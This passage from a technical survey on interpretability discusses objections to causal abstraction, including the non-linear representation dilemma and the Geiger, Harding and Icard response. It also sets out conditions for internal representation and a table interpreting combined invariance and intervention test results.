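The most general objection to causal abstraction is that a flexible enough alignment can do the computing that the investigator attributes to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if an alignment may use any invertible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The activations in a layer usually identify the input, so a flexible enough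 function can compute the algorithm's variables from them and find activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. With flexible alignments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at naming the person mentioned once, although they had learned nothing. Restricting alignments to rotations avoids the problem, but it could miss variables that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

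*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this result with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that a loose enough mapping makes almost any physical system carry out almost any computation. The paper accepts this conclusion but limits its importance. Even a strange alignment gives an investigator exact control over the network in the simple model's terms, so the paper grants that the network implements the algorithm. But it holds that a good explanation has to do more, and in particular should predict what happens with new inputs.

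Geiger, Harding and Icard compare two circuits for the task with two pairs of objects. The first compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. The second computes the final answer in one step from all four objects, and also computes whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. A translation can recover the missing comparison, since the second pair matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the comparison of the first pair. But "changing" the first comparison then means replacing the rule that computes the final answer. To handle new symbols, such as arrows, the first circuit needs only to recognise whether two arrows match, but nothing suggests that the second circuit could handle them. The three researchers cite the results of Huang and colleagues as evidence that alignments restricted to rotations can support such predictions.

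This defence makes tests in new environments part of the case for a causal explanation. It does not settle how many environments are enough. A very flexible alignment fitted to every environment of interest would also succeed in all of them. An investigator can make this less likely by choosing the type of alignment in advance, fitting it on some prompt families and scoring it on others. A network with random weights is a useful control, because a high score there would show that the alignment can produce one without anything the network learned.

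Geiger, Harding and Icard also list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong. For a judgement of harm, a probe can test the first condition and an edit can test the second. Testing the third requires cases where the model misjudges a request, such as when it internally classes a harmless question about museum swords as harmful and then refuses to answer. These cases also separate the model's judgement from whether the request is actually harmful.

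### Combining the two tests

Before combining the results, the investigator has to decide what counts as a successful edit. A reasonable standard is that, in every environment, setting Z to a value produces about the same rate of the behaviour as in cases that naturally have that value, while an edit of equal size in a random direction does not. Similarly, the candidate should pass the invariance test only if the remaining difference between environments is shown to be small.

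The two mixed results are common enough that each needs an explanation. The heads that Opiełka and colleagues chose for their causal effect resemble the third row of the table, because they had strong effects but changed with the format.

| Result | Likely explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance passes, edit works | Z causes the behaviour and carries the environments' influence, directly or through a later variable | Repeat both tests in environments that played no part in choosing Z or fitting the edit; hold later variables fixed to see whether the effect of Z passes through them |
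| Invariance passes, edit does not work | Z is a proxy for the cause or a copy of the output; the edit changed Z too little; other components compensated for it | Use a second reading to confirm that the edit changed Z; edit several layers together; find prompts on which Z and the suspected real cause differ |
| Invariance fails, edit works | Z is one of several causes; the environment also acts by another route; readings of Z contain errors; the edit disturbs other features or uses an abnormal pathway | Add a second candidate and repeat the invariance test; estimate reading errors in each environment; check whether the edit still works with later activity held in its normal range |
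| Invariance fails, edit does not work | Z does not cause the behaviour; the investigator measured and edited the wrong layer or position | Try the same concept at other layers and positions, using new data for the final test; if that fails, look for a new candidate among the prompts where the gap is largest |
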